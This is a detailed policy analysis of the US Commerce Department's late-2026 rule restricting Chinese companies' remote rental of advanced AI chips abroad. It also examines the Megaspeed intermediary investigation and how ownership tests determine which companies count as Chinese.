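On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that suppliers needed a licence to supply these companies even outside China. BIS's position was that the 2023 requirement continued to apply, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A supplier that sold to a Chinese subsidiary in the meantime may therefore have broken a rule that it thought was suspended. The guidance dealt with supplying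 chips and did not restrict renting them.

Meanwhile, Washington was relaxing its controls on sales to China itself. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications case by case for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. That includes Nvidia's H200 but not the B200. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the recipient to screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS was therefore already regulating remote access to some chips in China ten months before it did so for chips in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes Washington's signals in January as mixed, because Congress was trying to restrict rental just as the administration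 reopened sales.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Lawler argued that "physical export controls" did not reach the cloud, which gave China a way around them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

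The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among upcoming legislation. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China and asking the Commerce Department to track AI chips. The administration changed the regulations before any of these bills passed. This was faster, but it left BIS relying on a law that Congress wrote for the supply of items.

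### What the November rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applied before the public could comment. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Comments are open until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change the details. In its press release, BIS credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

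The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the regulations, is an end-use control, which means the licence requirement depends on how someone will use an item. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS decides on applications case by case, so the provision is not a ban. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) notes that BIS defined the chips by export classification and named no manufacturer.

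Under the rule, BIS still licenses the supply of chips, but whether a supplier needs a licence now depends on which customers the chips will serve. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export. A sale within the United States is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so section 744.24 does not appear to cover chips that a Chinese company rents in an American data center.

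The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a supplier disregards facts or avoids learning them. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat before selling Indosat the racks, so it could hardly have denied knowing who would use them. But a server maker that sells to a large cloud company may not know who will rent the machines next year. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers so that they can't easily claim ignorance.

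The control covers "direct or indirect" access, so a provider cannot avoid it by selling capacity to a reseller that serves a Chinese company. It also covers providing computing power "to or for" such a company, which should include an intermediary that runs jobs on the company's behalf. "To or for" is harder to apply when a Chinese company only sends questions to a finished model on someone else's chips, because the company uses computing power but does not control the cluster.

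Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so a provider can't stay below it by spreading one cluster over several connected buildings. BIS refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies", so it is unclear whether ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 B200s each would together exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster use the plural and suggest that operators consider separating the capacity that serves these customers. They also recommend commenting on how BIS adds up TPP.

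The licence requirement can arise after the chips are delivered. Suppose Birch buys 1,000 B200s for local hospitals and later rents them to Alder. The new use is an in-country transfer, so the owner or operator must obtain a licence before making the change, even if it took no part in the original sale. Birch also cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* exemption, which covers foreign-made products if US content makes up only a small share of their value.

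Data centers that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS mainly intends to enforce the rule by cutting off supplies to operators without a licence. It would struggle to collect a fine from a Malaysian operator with no American business, but it can stop that operator from buying Nvidia's next generation of chips. Qualifying shipments that were already on their way have a separate grace period of about a month.

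BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show someone. It considers them less dangerous to national security than advanced AI models.

A second licence requirement depends on the destination, regardless of the customer. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This exemption does not cover the end-use licence required by section 744.24. Oracle can therefore equip a data center in Johor, Malaysia, without a destination licence, but its supplier still needs an end-use licence if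 the supplier knows that the chips will provide ByteDance with more than the permitted amount.

BIS also tightened its checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for certain designers and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. The table shows how the US chip rules treat common arrangements in Malaysia, assuming no party is on the Entity List.

| Arrangement in Malaysia | November 17, 2023 to November 18, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
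|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys advanced chips | Licence required, though many suppliers were unsure from May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence required |
| A Chinese company rents up to 12,000,000 TPP from chips already installed | No licence | No licence |
| A Chinese company rents more than that | No licence | Licence required, except for recommender systems; existing services have until February 17, 2027 |
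| A Malaysian company buys chips for local customers | No licence in practice | Licence required because of the destination |
| A US company buys chips for the same customers | No licence in practice | No licence if the supplier files reports |

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has 15,832 TPP by the formula given earlier. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP. The limit in chips is therefore:

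12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 334 B200s exceed it

The new limit equals about 42 servers with eight B200s each, which is small compared with the known deals. At 36,000 TPP per chip, INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia comes to nearly seven times the limit, Tencent's Datasection contract to 45 times, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia to 108 times. According to an analysis from Fudan University, a draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have treated small purchases more lightly, and that tier went up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. A GB300 is at least as powerful as a B200, so the tier reached at least three times the new limit, although it applied to buyers in general and not to Chinese renters.

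With the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for ByteDance's cluster (16-bit training, 35% utilization and a 90-day run), 334 B200s could perform:

334 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 operations

This is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so matching GPT-4's training would take almost two and a half years. But developers have since learned to train good models with less compute. DeepSeek's V3 was one of the best open models when it came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek reported that its final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. On 757 H100s, just under the limit, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months. So a sponsor could train a model of V3's size without anyone needing an end-use licence, though not one that competes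 with the leading models of late 2026.

The limit applies to the computing power available at once, not the total over time, so a customer can stay just below it for years. It can also rent from several providers, since the rule adds up only linked data centers. Seven unconnected providers with 333 B200s each could replace INF Tech's cluster. Replacing ByteDance's planned cluster would take 109 providers, which is hardly practical, and the chips could not easily work together on one training run. Any network that let them do so would probably make the data centers "linked". But if the customer connected the sites with its own software, each provider might see only a modest local contract, and neither the provider nor its supplier would necessarily have "knowledge" of the rest.

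The limit is also far below the size that satellites can reliably detect. A cluster of 758 H100s needs roughly 1 MW, a tenth of Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold. For clusters between these sizes, BIS would have to rely on records and informants.

### The recommender exemption

TikTok depends on a recommender system, so ByteDance could lawfully use large numbers of B200s in Thailand or Malaysia to choose videos, provided that the supplier has any destination licence it needs. ByteDance could also train a language model on the same chips by running a different job on the cluster, without any shipment or change of tenant. This change of use would require a licence, but ByteDance's engineers might be the only people who know about it.

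A provider could look for signs of the switch. Heim and colleagues expect providers to be able to tell training from running a finished model, but that distinction wouldn't reveal the switch because recommender systems need training too. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, so training them uses memory and networks differently than training a language model does. This clue is becoming less reliable because newer recommenders often use the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A chip supplier has even less evidence, since at the time of sale it has little more than what the buyer says about its plans.

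### Were the earlier deals lawful, and can BIS regulate cloud services?

BIS also commented in the rule on the legal status of past data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster call these comments "significant but contestable". They matter greatly to companies like Aolani, Indosat and Nscale because, if their projects already needed licences, the government could in principle pursue the companies and their suppliers for sales that Nvidia has publicly defended as lawful.

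BIS has described the older licence requirement in two ways, which gives prosecutors a possible argument. Its May guidance said suppliers needed a licence to export chips "to" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, while the November rule describes the existing requirement as covering chips "for" such companies. Indosat bought its racks with INF Tech already lined up as the user, so a prosecutor could argue that the chips were for INF Tech from the beginning. The defense could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. It could add that BIS itself presents section 744.24 as a new control, which would have been much less necessary if the old requirement had already covered rental on this scale. The defense seems to have the better argument, at least where the provider was an independent business that kept the chips.

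BIS's power over future rentals is firmer, but how firm depends on the case. Export regulators have long attached conditions to the use of the goods they license, and refusing to let Aivres ship servers for a particular use is a familiar exercise of that power. BIS's authority is less clear when a data center that received its chips lawfully now takes on a Chinese customer. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though no chip moves and the customer never possesses one. An operator could answer that it is only providing computing capacity, which BIS told the industry for 17 years was outside the regulations. Wiley concludes that the new rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

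Lawler's bill would give BIS clearer legal authority. But BIS's opponents can argue that the bill shows the agency lacks this authority today, since the House voted by a large majority to add a power that BIS now says it already has. A court may never decide who is right, because the Export Control Reform Act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, and a company that depends on Nvidia's chips has good reason not to provoke the agency that licenses them.

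### Should governments restrict rental at all?

Supporters of the rule argue that the chip ban makes little sense without it. The ban is supposed to limit what Chinese developers can train, and a developer that rents 36,000 B200s can train the same model as one that owns them. ChinaTalk's estimates support their case, since they suggest that Chinese firms get more computing power from rented clusters abroad than from all the chips made in China. To replace all of that rented capacity, Chinese chipmakers would have to more than double the domestic stock.

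Nvidia and other critics of export limits expect Chinese chipmakers to do that in time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls on China a failure in May 2025 because they had deprived Nvidia of much of the Chinese market and encouraged its rivals there. Critics of the Diffusion Rule made a similar argument about other countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts their view that governments unable to get American chips freely would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology. The argument applies most directly to the new licence requirement for five countries, which affects Malaysian and Brazilian buyers even if they have no Chinese customers.

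The rule's first weeks provide some evidence for both sides. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and China's largest internet companies began to shift part of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers. Critics had predicted this shift, but it helps China's AI developers only if domestic chips are good enough and available in sufficient numbers, which the budget changes don't establish. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and these could raise the policy's cost for American companies.

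Another objection is that restrictions on rental could push developers toward smuggled chips, which the United States would find harder to monitor and couldn't shut off. A provider can lock out a customer that rents chips, and a government can ask the provider for its records, but nobody can switch off an ordinary accelerator that smugglers have already delivered to China. Smuggling was already extensive while renting was legal. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which is about 1.2 million chips if each uses as much power as an H100. Some renters will probably turn to smuggled chips, but these are expensive and hard to assemble into a large modern cluster, so they are unlikely to replace all the capacity that Chinese firms now rent.

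The objection is stronger for rental that continues in disguise. Before November 19, a Chinese company had little legal reason to hide its parent from a foreign provider, and ByteDance could sign a contract with Nscale through a subsidiary that anyone could trace. A company that wants more than 333 B200s now has a reason to use a front company, split its order or describe its language model as a recommender system. The provider benefits from asking few questions, because it could lose both the customer and its supply of chips if the customer answered truthfully.

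## What does the Megaspeed case show about intermediaries?

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within about two years. It rented chips to Alibaba, and US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it broke export controls. Customs data, company filings and internal contracts make it the best-documented intermediary so far. These records show that Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars and that an Alibaba subsidiary had a large financial stake in its business, but not that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Megaspeed, Alibaba and the Chinese government deny wrongdoing, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed were known as of early December 2026.

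### From a games company to Swiftdata

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, a spinoff of a Chinese video game business. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces its later history through Singapore's company register. In March 2023 the company changed its name to Megaspeed International, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. Reports of a holding company in the British Virgin Islands may refer to Huang Le Limited. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, took over all of Megaspeed's shares, and Alice Huang's directorship ended. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is now the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

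Accounts differ on when Megaspeed started. Bloomberg dates it to 2023 and calls Alice Huang its founder. It also reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). But AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner only in November 2023, eight months after it changed its name. The four days would fit better if Bloomberg was counting from the reorganization that November, or if Nvidia had given another kind of approval earlier. If Nvidia's compliance staff had only four days to clear the company, they could hardly have learned much about who was behind it.

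The more important disagreement is about who controlled Megaspeed after 2023. AsiaOne reports that Alice Huang transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, but CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) still calls her the controlling shareholder. Nvidia said in late 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations were entirely outside China, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. If Huang kept control through Swiftdata, Nvidia may have relied on the names in the register. US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, 19 months after her registered directorship ended, so she ran the company for longer than the register suggests. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025.

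Control matters because of the US headquarters rule, which took effect in November 2023, the same month Swiftdata took over Megaspeed. The timing alone is weak evidence of evasion, since the shares had already passed to Huang Le Limited in March. An owner's nationality also doesn't determine where a company has its headquarters. But if a company in China secretly controlled Swiftdata, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that US officials have been investigating both the ownership structure and possible smuggling.

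Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found seven subsidiaries in five countries in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts. AsiaOne places three in Malaysia and one each in Indonesia, Thailand, Australia and the United States. Even governments disagree about where the companies are based. When BIS blacklisted several of them in November 2026, it listed three firms under Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. Malaysia's trade ministry counted only two of the blacklisted firms as Malaysian, according to Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*.

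An official also could not have learned much about Megaspeed or Swiftdata by visiting the addresses on file. Reporters from The Straits Times saw no sign of activity at Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025. When they visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. Many genuine companies register at an address where none of their staff work, so this does not prove that Swiftdata is a shell.

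### 136,000 chips and the gap in the count

From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Thairath Online, which says Bloomberg derived the figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, compared with about 61,000 Blackwells in all the rentals discussed earlier that have published chip counts. If Megaspeed's Blackwells were as powerful as the B200, they alone would equal at least 155,000 H100s, or about 15% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the compute Chinese firms rent abroad. The customs data do not show how many of the chips Chinese customers used.

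Nvidia may not have sold these chips directly to Megaspeed, because server makers and sometimes other intermediaries stand between Nvidia and the buyer, as Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) explains. Megaspeed also bought from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). This link alone did not make the purchases unlawful, because the Entity List restricts supplies to listed companies. To count everything that reached Megaspeed, an investigator would need the server makers' sales records as well as Nvidia's.

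Some of the chips went to Sedenak Tech Park, a data center site in Johor. US workers found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders there still in their boxes, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported much more hardware than appeared to be in use, according to Crypto News Navigator.

Both findings have an innocent explanation. A growing cloud company buys servers before its buildings are ready, and chips that arrived in late 2025 might not have been running by the time Bloomberg made its comparison. Powering all 136,000 chips would take roughly 200 MW, not counting cooling, so Megaspeed could easily have fallen behind. But boxed servers are the easiest to ship on to China, and inspectors can't tell from a single visit whether servers are being stored or diverted. They would have to record the serial numbers and return later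 to see whether the same machines were there, a method a later section examines. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant without waiting for an official finding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Bridge was then trying to raise about $6 billion to expand in Thailand and at least $5 billion in loans for Malaysia, and a tenant suspected of smuggling could have worried its lenders. The removal protected Bridge, but it may not have helped investigators, because a tenant has to move its servers elsewhere when its lease ends.

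### Alibaba's money

Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, connects Megaspeed to Alibaba. Its registered address is Lazada One, a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping company Lazada (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). AsiaOne reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. In return, Apex received a pledge over some of their assets. The person said that data center firms and their customers often make such arrangements.

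Much of the pledge came from Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. Company filings confirm that Apex has a legal claim over those assets but do not give the amount. Apex therefore had a strong interest in the survival of a company that did not carry Alibaba's name.

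Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records. They cover 110 contracts that the company approved in 2024 and 2025, with transactions worth $13.3 billion, according to The News International's *Megaspeed's $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). That is almost three times the value of the chips in the customs data. But the total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, and about $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian units, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). For example, a deposit from Apex, the purchase of servers with that money and the rental of those servers to Apex could all be in the total. The gap therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the chips are missing.

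The contracts could matter more for showing whether Apex was buying hardware or renting computing capacity. According to The Straits Times, Apex made agreements both for Blackwell-based systems and for computing capacity through 2028. At the time, only a purchase would have required a US licence. A contract for "systems" could be a purchase or a rental, depending on who owned the machines and who could move them.

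### Was Megaspeed a front for Alibaba?

The earlier example of Birch and Cedar suggests checking where the capital comes from, who bears the risk of loss and who controls the directors.

Apex seems to have supplied much of the capital. Its $4.2 billion would cover about 90% of the $4.6 billion in chips that Megaspeed imported, but the real share is lower because other companies received part of the money. It is less clear who bore the risk of loss. Apex's deposits were refundable, so Megaspeed had to repay them if a deal failed, as an independent company would, but it may have had little except the servers to repay them with. No public information shows that Alibaba has the right to dismiss Tan Yong Pong as a director, although a creditor with a claim over a whole business can often appoint someone to run it after a default.

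On this evidence, Megaspeed looks more like a provider that depended heavily on one customer than a company Alibaba secretly owned. It could still have been a front for someone else. US officials suspected Alice Huang of acting for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Singapore said it had not investigated her for espionage.

The pledge raises a legal problem that an ordinary loan would not. If Speedmatrix failed to repay Apex, Apex could in principle claim Speedmatrix's servers, but it would need a US licence to take them over. Either Apex expected never to use this right, or it planned to have the servers sold to someone else. A regulator who saw the pledge in 2024 could have asked which was true.

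### What investigators knew, and when

The US inquiry began before the first news reports. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring of chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. Around the same time, Nvidia asked Dell and Supermicro to check that their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a December 2024 report that Fortune cites. That request was not specific to Megaspeed.

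Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. Its police are looking into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, which would be an offense under Singapore's own law. A buyer might make one by misstating where the servers will go. The police are not enforcing US export controls. According to CryptoRank, they described the matter as "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". By November 2026 the investigation covered Megaspeed and six people linked to it.

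In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Neither department has published what the agents found. AsiaOne places the check in Singapore, but the customs data put the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Agents in Singapore could question managers and perhaps read contracts, but they could not count servers in other countries.

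The public learned of these steps much later. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had found no diversion, months after it had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list. These facts are compatible, because a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution. But a landlord or server maker that relied on the public statement would not have known about the listing. In November 2026 Megaspeed's website still described the company as an Nvidia Cloud Partner.

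| Date | Signal | Who had it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to November 2023 | New name, two changes of owner | Singapore's company register | At the time, to anyone who looked |
| 2023 to November 2025 | Imports of about 136,000 chips | Malaysian and Indonesian customs | December 2025 |
| 2024 | Suspicious activity in chip monitoring | US Commerce Department | November 2026 |
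| 2024 and 2025 | Contracts and deposits involving Apex | Megaspeed and Apex | November and December 2026 |
| February 2025 | Possible false declarations | Singapore authorities | October 2025 |
| May 2025 | Records of sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia, at Commerce's request | The request, in November 2026 |
| June 2025 | "No sell" listing | Nvidia | November 2026 |
| June 2025 | End-use check and interview | BIS and Singapore police | November 2026, without the findings |
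| By October 2025 | Servers still in boxes in Johor | US workers | October 2025 |
| November 2026 | Serial number of a rack in Shanghai | A Chinese bank and regulators | November 27, 2026 |

Nobody had all of this information. Customs officers could see the chips arriving but had no reason to know about Apex's deposits. Apex knew what it had paid for, while Nvidia knew at least part of what had gone to Megaspeed. Governments evidently did not share all their evidence with each other, even after the joint visit in June 2025. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" help from the United States, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department.

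Seventeen months passed between the end-use check and the blacklisting of Megaspeed, and missing information was only part of the reason. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, blamed Commerce, saying that many other departments had been pushing for the listing. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. If Trump's explanation is right, better records would not have led to an earlier listing. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, proposed a law that would have forced Commerce to decide within 30 days.

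### A listing based on risk

On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names them as Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). BIS will apply a presumption of denial to any application for a licence to supply them. BIS also listed 7Road International as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies, so buying under the old name would not avoid the restriction.

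BIS based the decision on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. It did not say that any of them had diverted chips, or identify particular chips, users or sites. Such a risk is enough for the Entity List, which requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. The joint statement a week earlier referred only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". The departments mentioned 17 people charged in six separate chip-smuggling investigations, but no charges in the Megaspeed case.

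Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use all legal avenues. This denial is compatible with the evidence that Apex financed Megaspeed and rented computing power from it, since Apex could lawfully have done both. Megaspeed says it follows US and local law, and on November 12 it announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips and review its compliance. An honest count that matched serial numbers to import records would answer many of the open questions, but Megaspeed is paying for the review, and outsiders could judge it only if Megaspeed published the details.

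Some supporters of stricter controls doubted that the listing was strong enough. BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to extend such listings to foreign-made products containing US technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS could block sales of Nvidia's chips without it, since most of them come from Taiwan. BIS replied that other rules already gave it authority over all advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The dispute may have little practical effect, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed and the new destination rule covers Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

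The listing doesn't by itself stop Apex from renting chips that Megaspeed already has running, just as iFlytek rented chips after its own listing. But repairs will become harder as American spare parts run short, and Malaysia has advised data centers not to host the blacklisted firms. The new rule on remote access threatens Apex's agreements more directly, if Apex rents more than the rule allows. Some of those agreements run to 2028.

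### A Blackwell rack in Shanghai

The most concrete evidence of restricted chips in China came on November 27, four days after the listing, when Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), one of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The rack would have contained 72 Blackwell chips.

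Bloomberg traced the rack through its serial number, which the lender, Shanghai Innovation Bank, had included in a filing to Chinese regulators. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*). It was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, whose parent is in Tokyo, had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency.

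One rack would not normally secure a loan as large as Shuoyao's $14 million, since Indosat paid about $3 million per rack for 32 earlier Blackwell racks. The collateral may have included other equipment, or the banned rack may have been worth far more in Shanghai than in Jakarta. The bank may also have relied on Shuoyao's other income.

The filings are good evidence that someone diverted Blackwell hardware to China, unless the suppliers had a licence that nobody has mentioned. They are much weaker evidence against Megaspeed. CFi.CN's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, says that the site also had Nvidia's older H200 chips, that equipment had passed through several hands and that the route to Shanghai was unclear. Shuoyao described its relationship with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". One rack holds only about 0.05% as many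 chips as Megaspeed imported. To connect the rack to Megaspeed, an investigator would have to find its serial number in the records of a sale to the company. Gigabyte should know who first bought the rack, and Commerce can ask for that record.

Lenders produced some of the most useful evidence in this case. Apex's claim over Speedmatrix was in company filings, and Shuoyao's lender recorded the serial number of its rack. Creditors have good reason to document their collateral, because otherwise another creditor may claim the same assets. An intermediary that borrows billions of dollars to buy chips therefore finds it hard to hide its financing, even if its shareholders' names reveal little. A sponsor rich enough to buy the chips without a secured loan could avoid creating these records.

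## What would ownership disclosure reveal?

Ownership records would usually expose a sponsor that holds shares in a foreign data center company, provided the company files honestly and the investigator is allowed to see them. They would reveal little about a sponsor that owns no shares but pays for everything. What they show also depends on the definition of ownership, because a company can be domestic under one legal test and foreign under another.

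### Whose company is it?

The simplest test is the country where a company is incorporated. This is quick to check, but companies can incorporate almost anywhere. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all incorporated in the Cayman Islands, though they are generally regarded as Chinese.

A second test, used in US chip rules, is where a company is headquartered, but the term is ambiguous. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents US chipmakers, asked BIS whether "headquartered" meant something simple, like the place of incorporation, or a judgment based on several facts. On the first reading, Alibaba would escape the rules on Chinese companies. A Delaware shell company might also count as American and so be exempt from the new destination licences, which Morrison Foerster explain do not apply to US-headquartered buyers. The second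 reading makes more sense but leaves difficult cases, such as a start-up whose founders have moved to Singapore while its engineers remain in Shanghai.

The ultimate-parent test works well for a subsidiary of a large group, but some ownership chains end with a person, who has no headquarters. If a citizen of state A lives in state C and owns all of Cedar, Cedar may be its own ultimate parent, located in state C. BIS expects suppliers to check their customers for any ownership or control by "persons" in the restricted countries, and Crowell & Moring likewise advise exporters to trace their customers' beneficial owners. A supplier could therefore find a Chinese owner and still be unsure whether it needs a licence.

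Other tests set a shareholding threshold, often 25% or 50%. Because a shareholder can stay just below any threshold, many laws also count control by other means, such as a right to appoint directors or an agreement on how to vote. Malaysian law, for example, counts anyone with "ultimate effective control" of a company as a beneficial owner, according to Oh's *Improving corporate transparency*.

### The suspended 50% rule

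In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, under which any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on the Entity List automatically faced the same restrictions as those owners. Until then, a listing covered a company's branches but not its "legally distinct" foreign subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could set up new foreign companies faster than it could add them to the list.

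BIS adds the stakes of different listed owners together. In its example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, so C is restricted. If C owns 50% of company D, D is restricted as well, even though A and B together have only a 25% economic interest in it. Once C is restricted, BIS counts its whole stake in D instead of multiplying percentages down the chain.

The rule tests ownership rather than control, as Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues New 50 Percent Rule on Affiliation* points out. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors only as a "red flag" that requires the supplier to investigate. If a supplier knows that a customer has a listed owner but can't determine the percentage, it must find out, identify an applicable exception or apply for a licence. BIS can penalize even an honest mistake. It also acknowledged that accurate ownership data is hard to get in some countries,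 so suppliers would have had to determine ownership from records that might not show it.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. The agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China.

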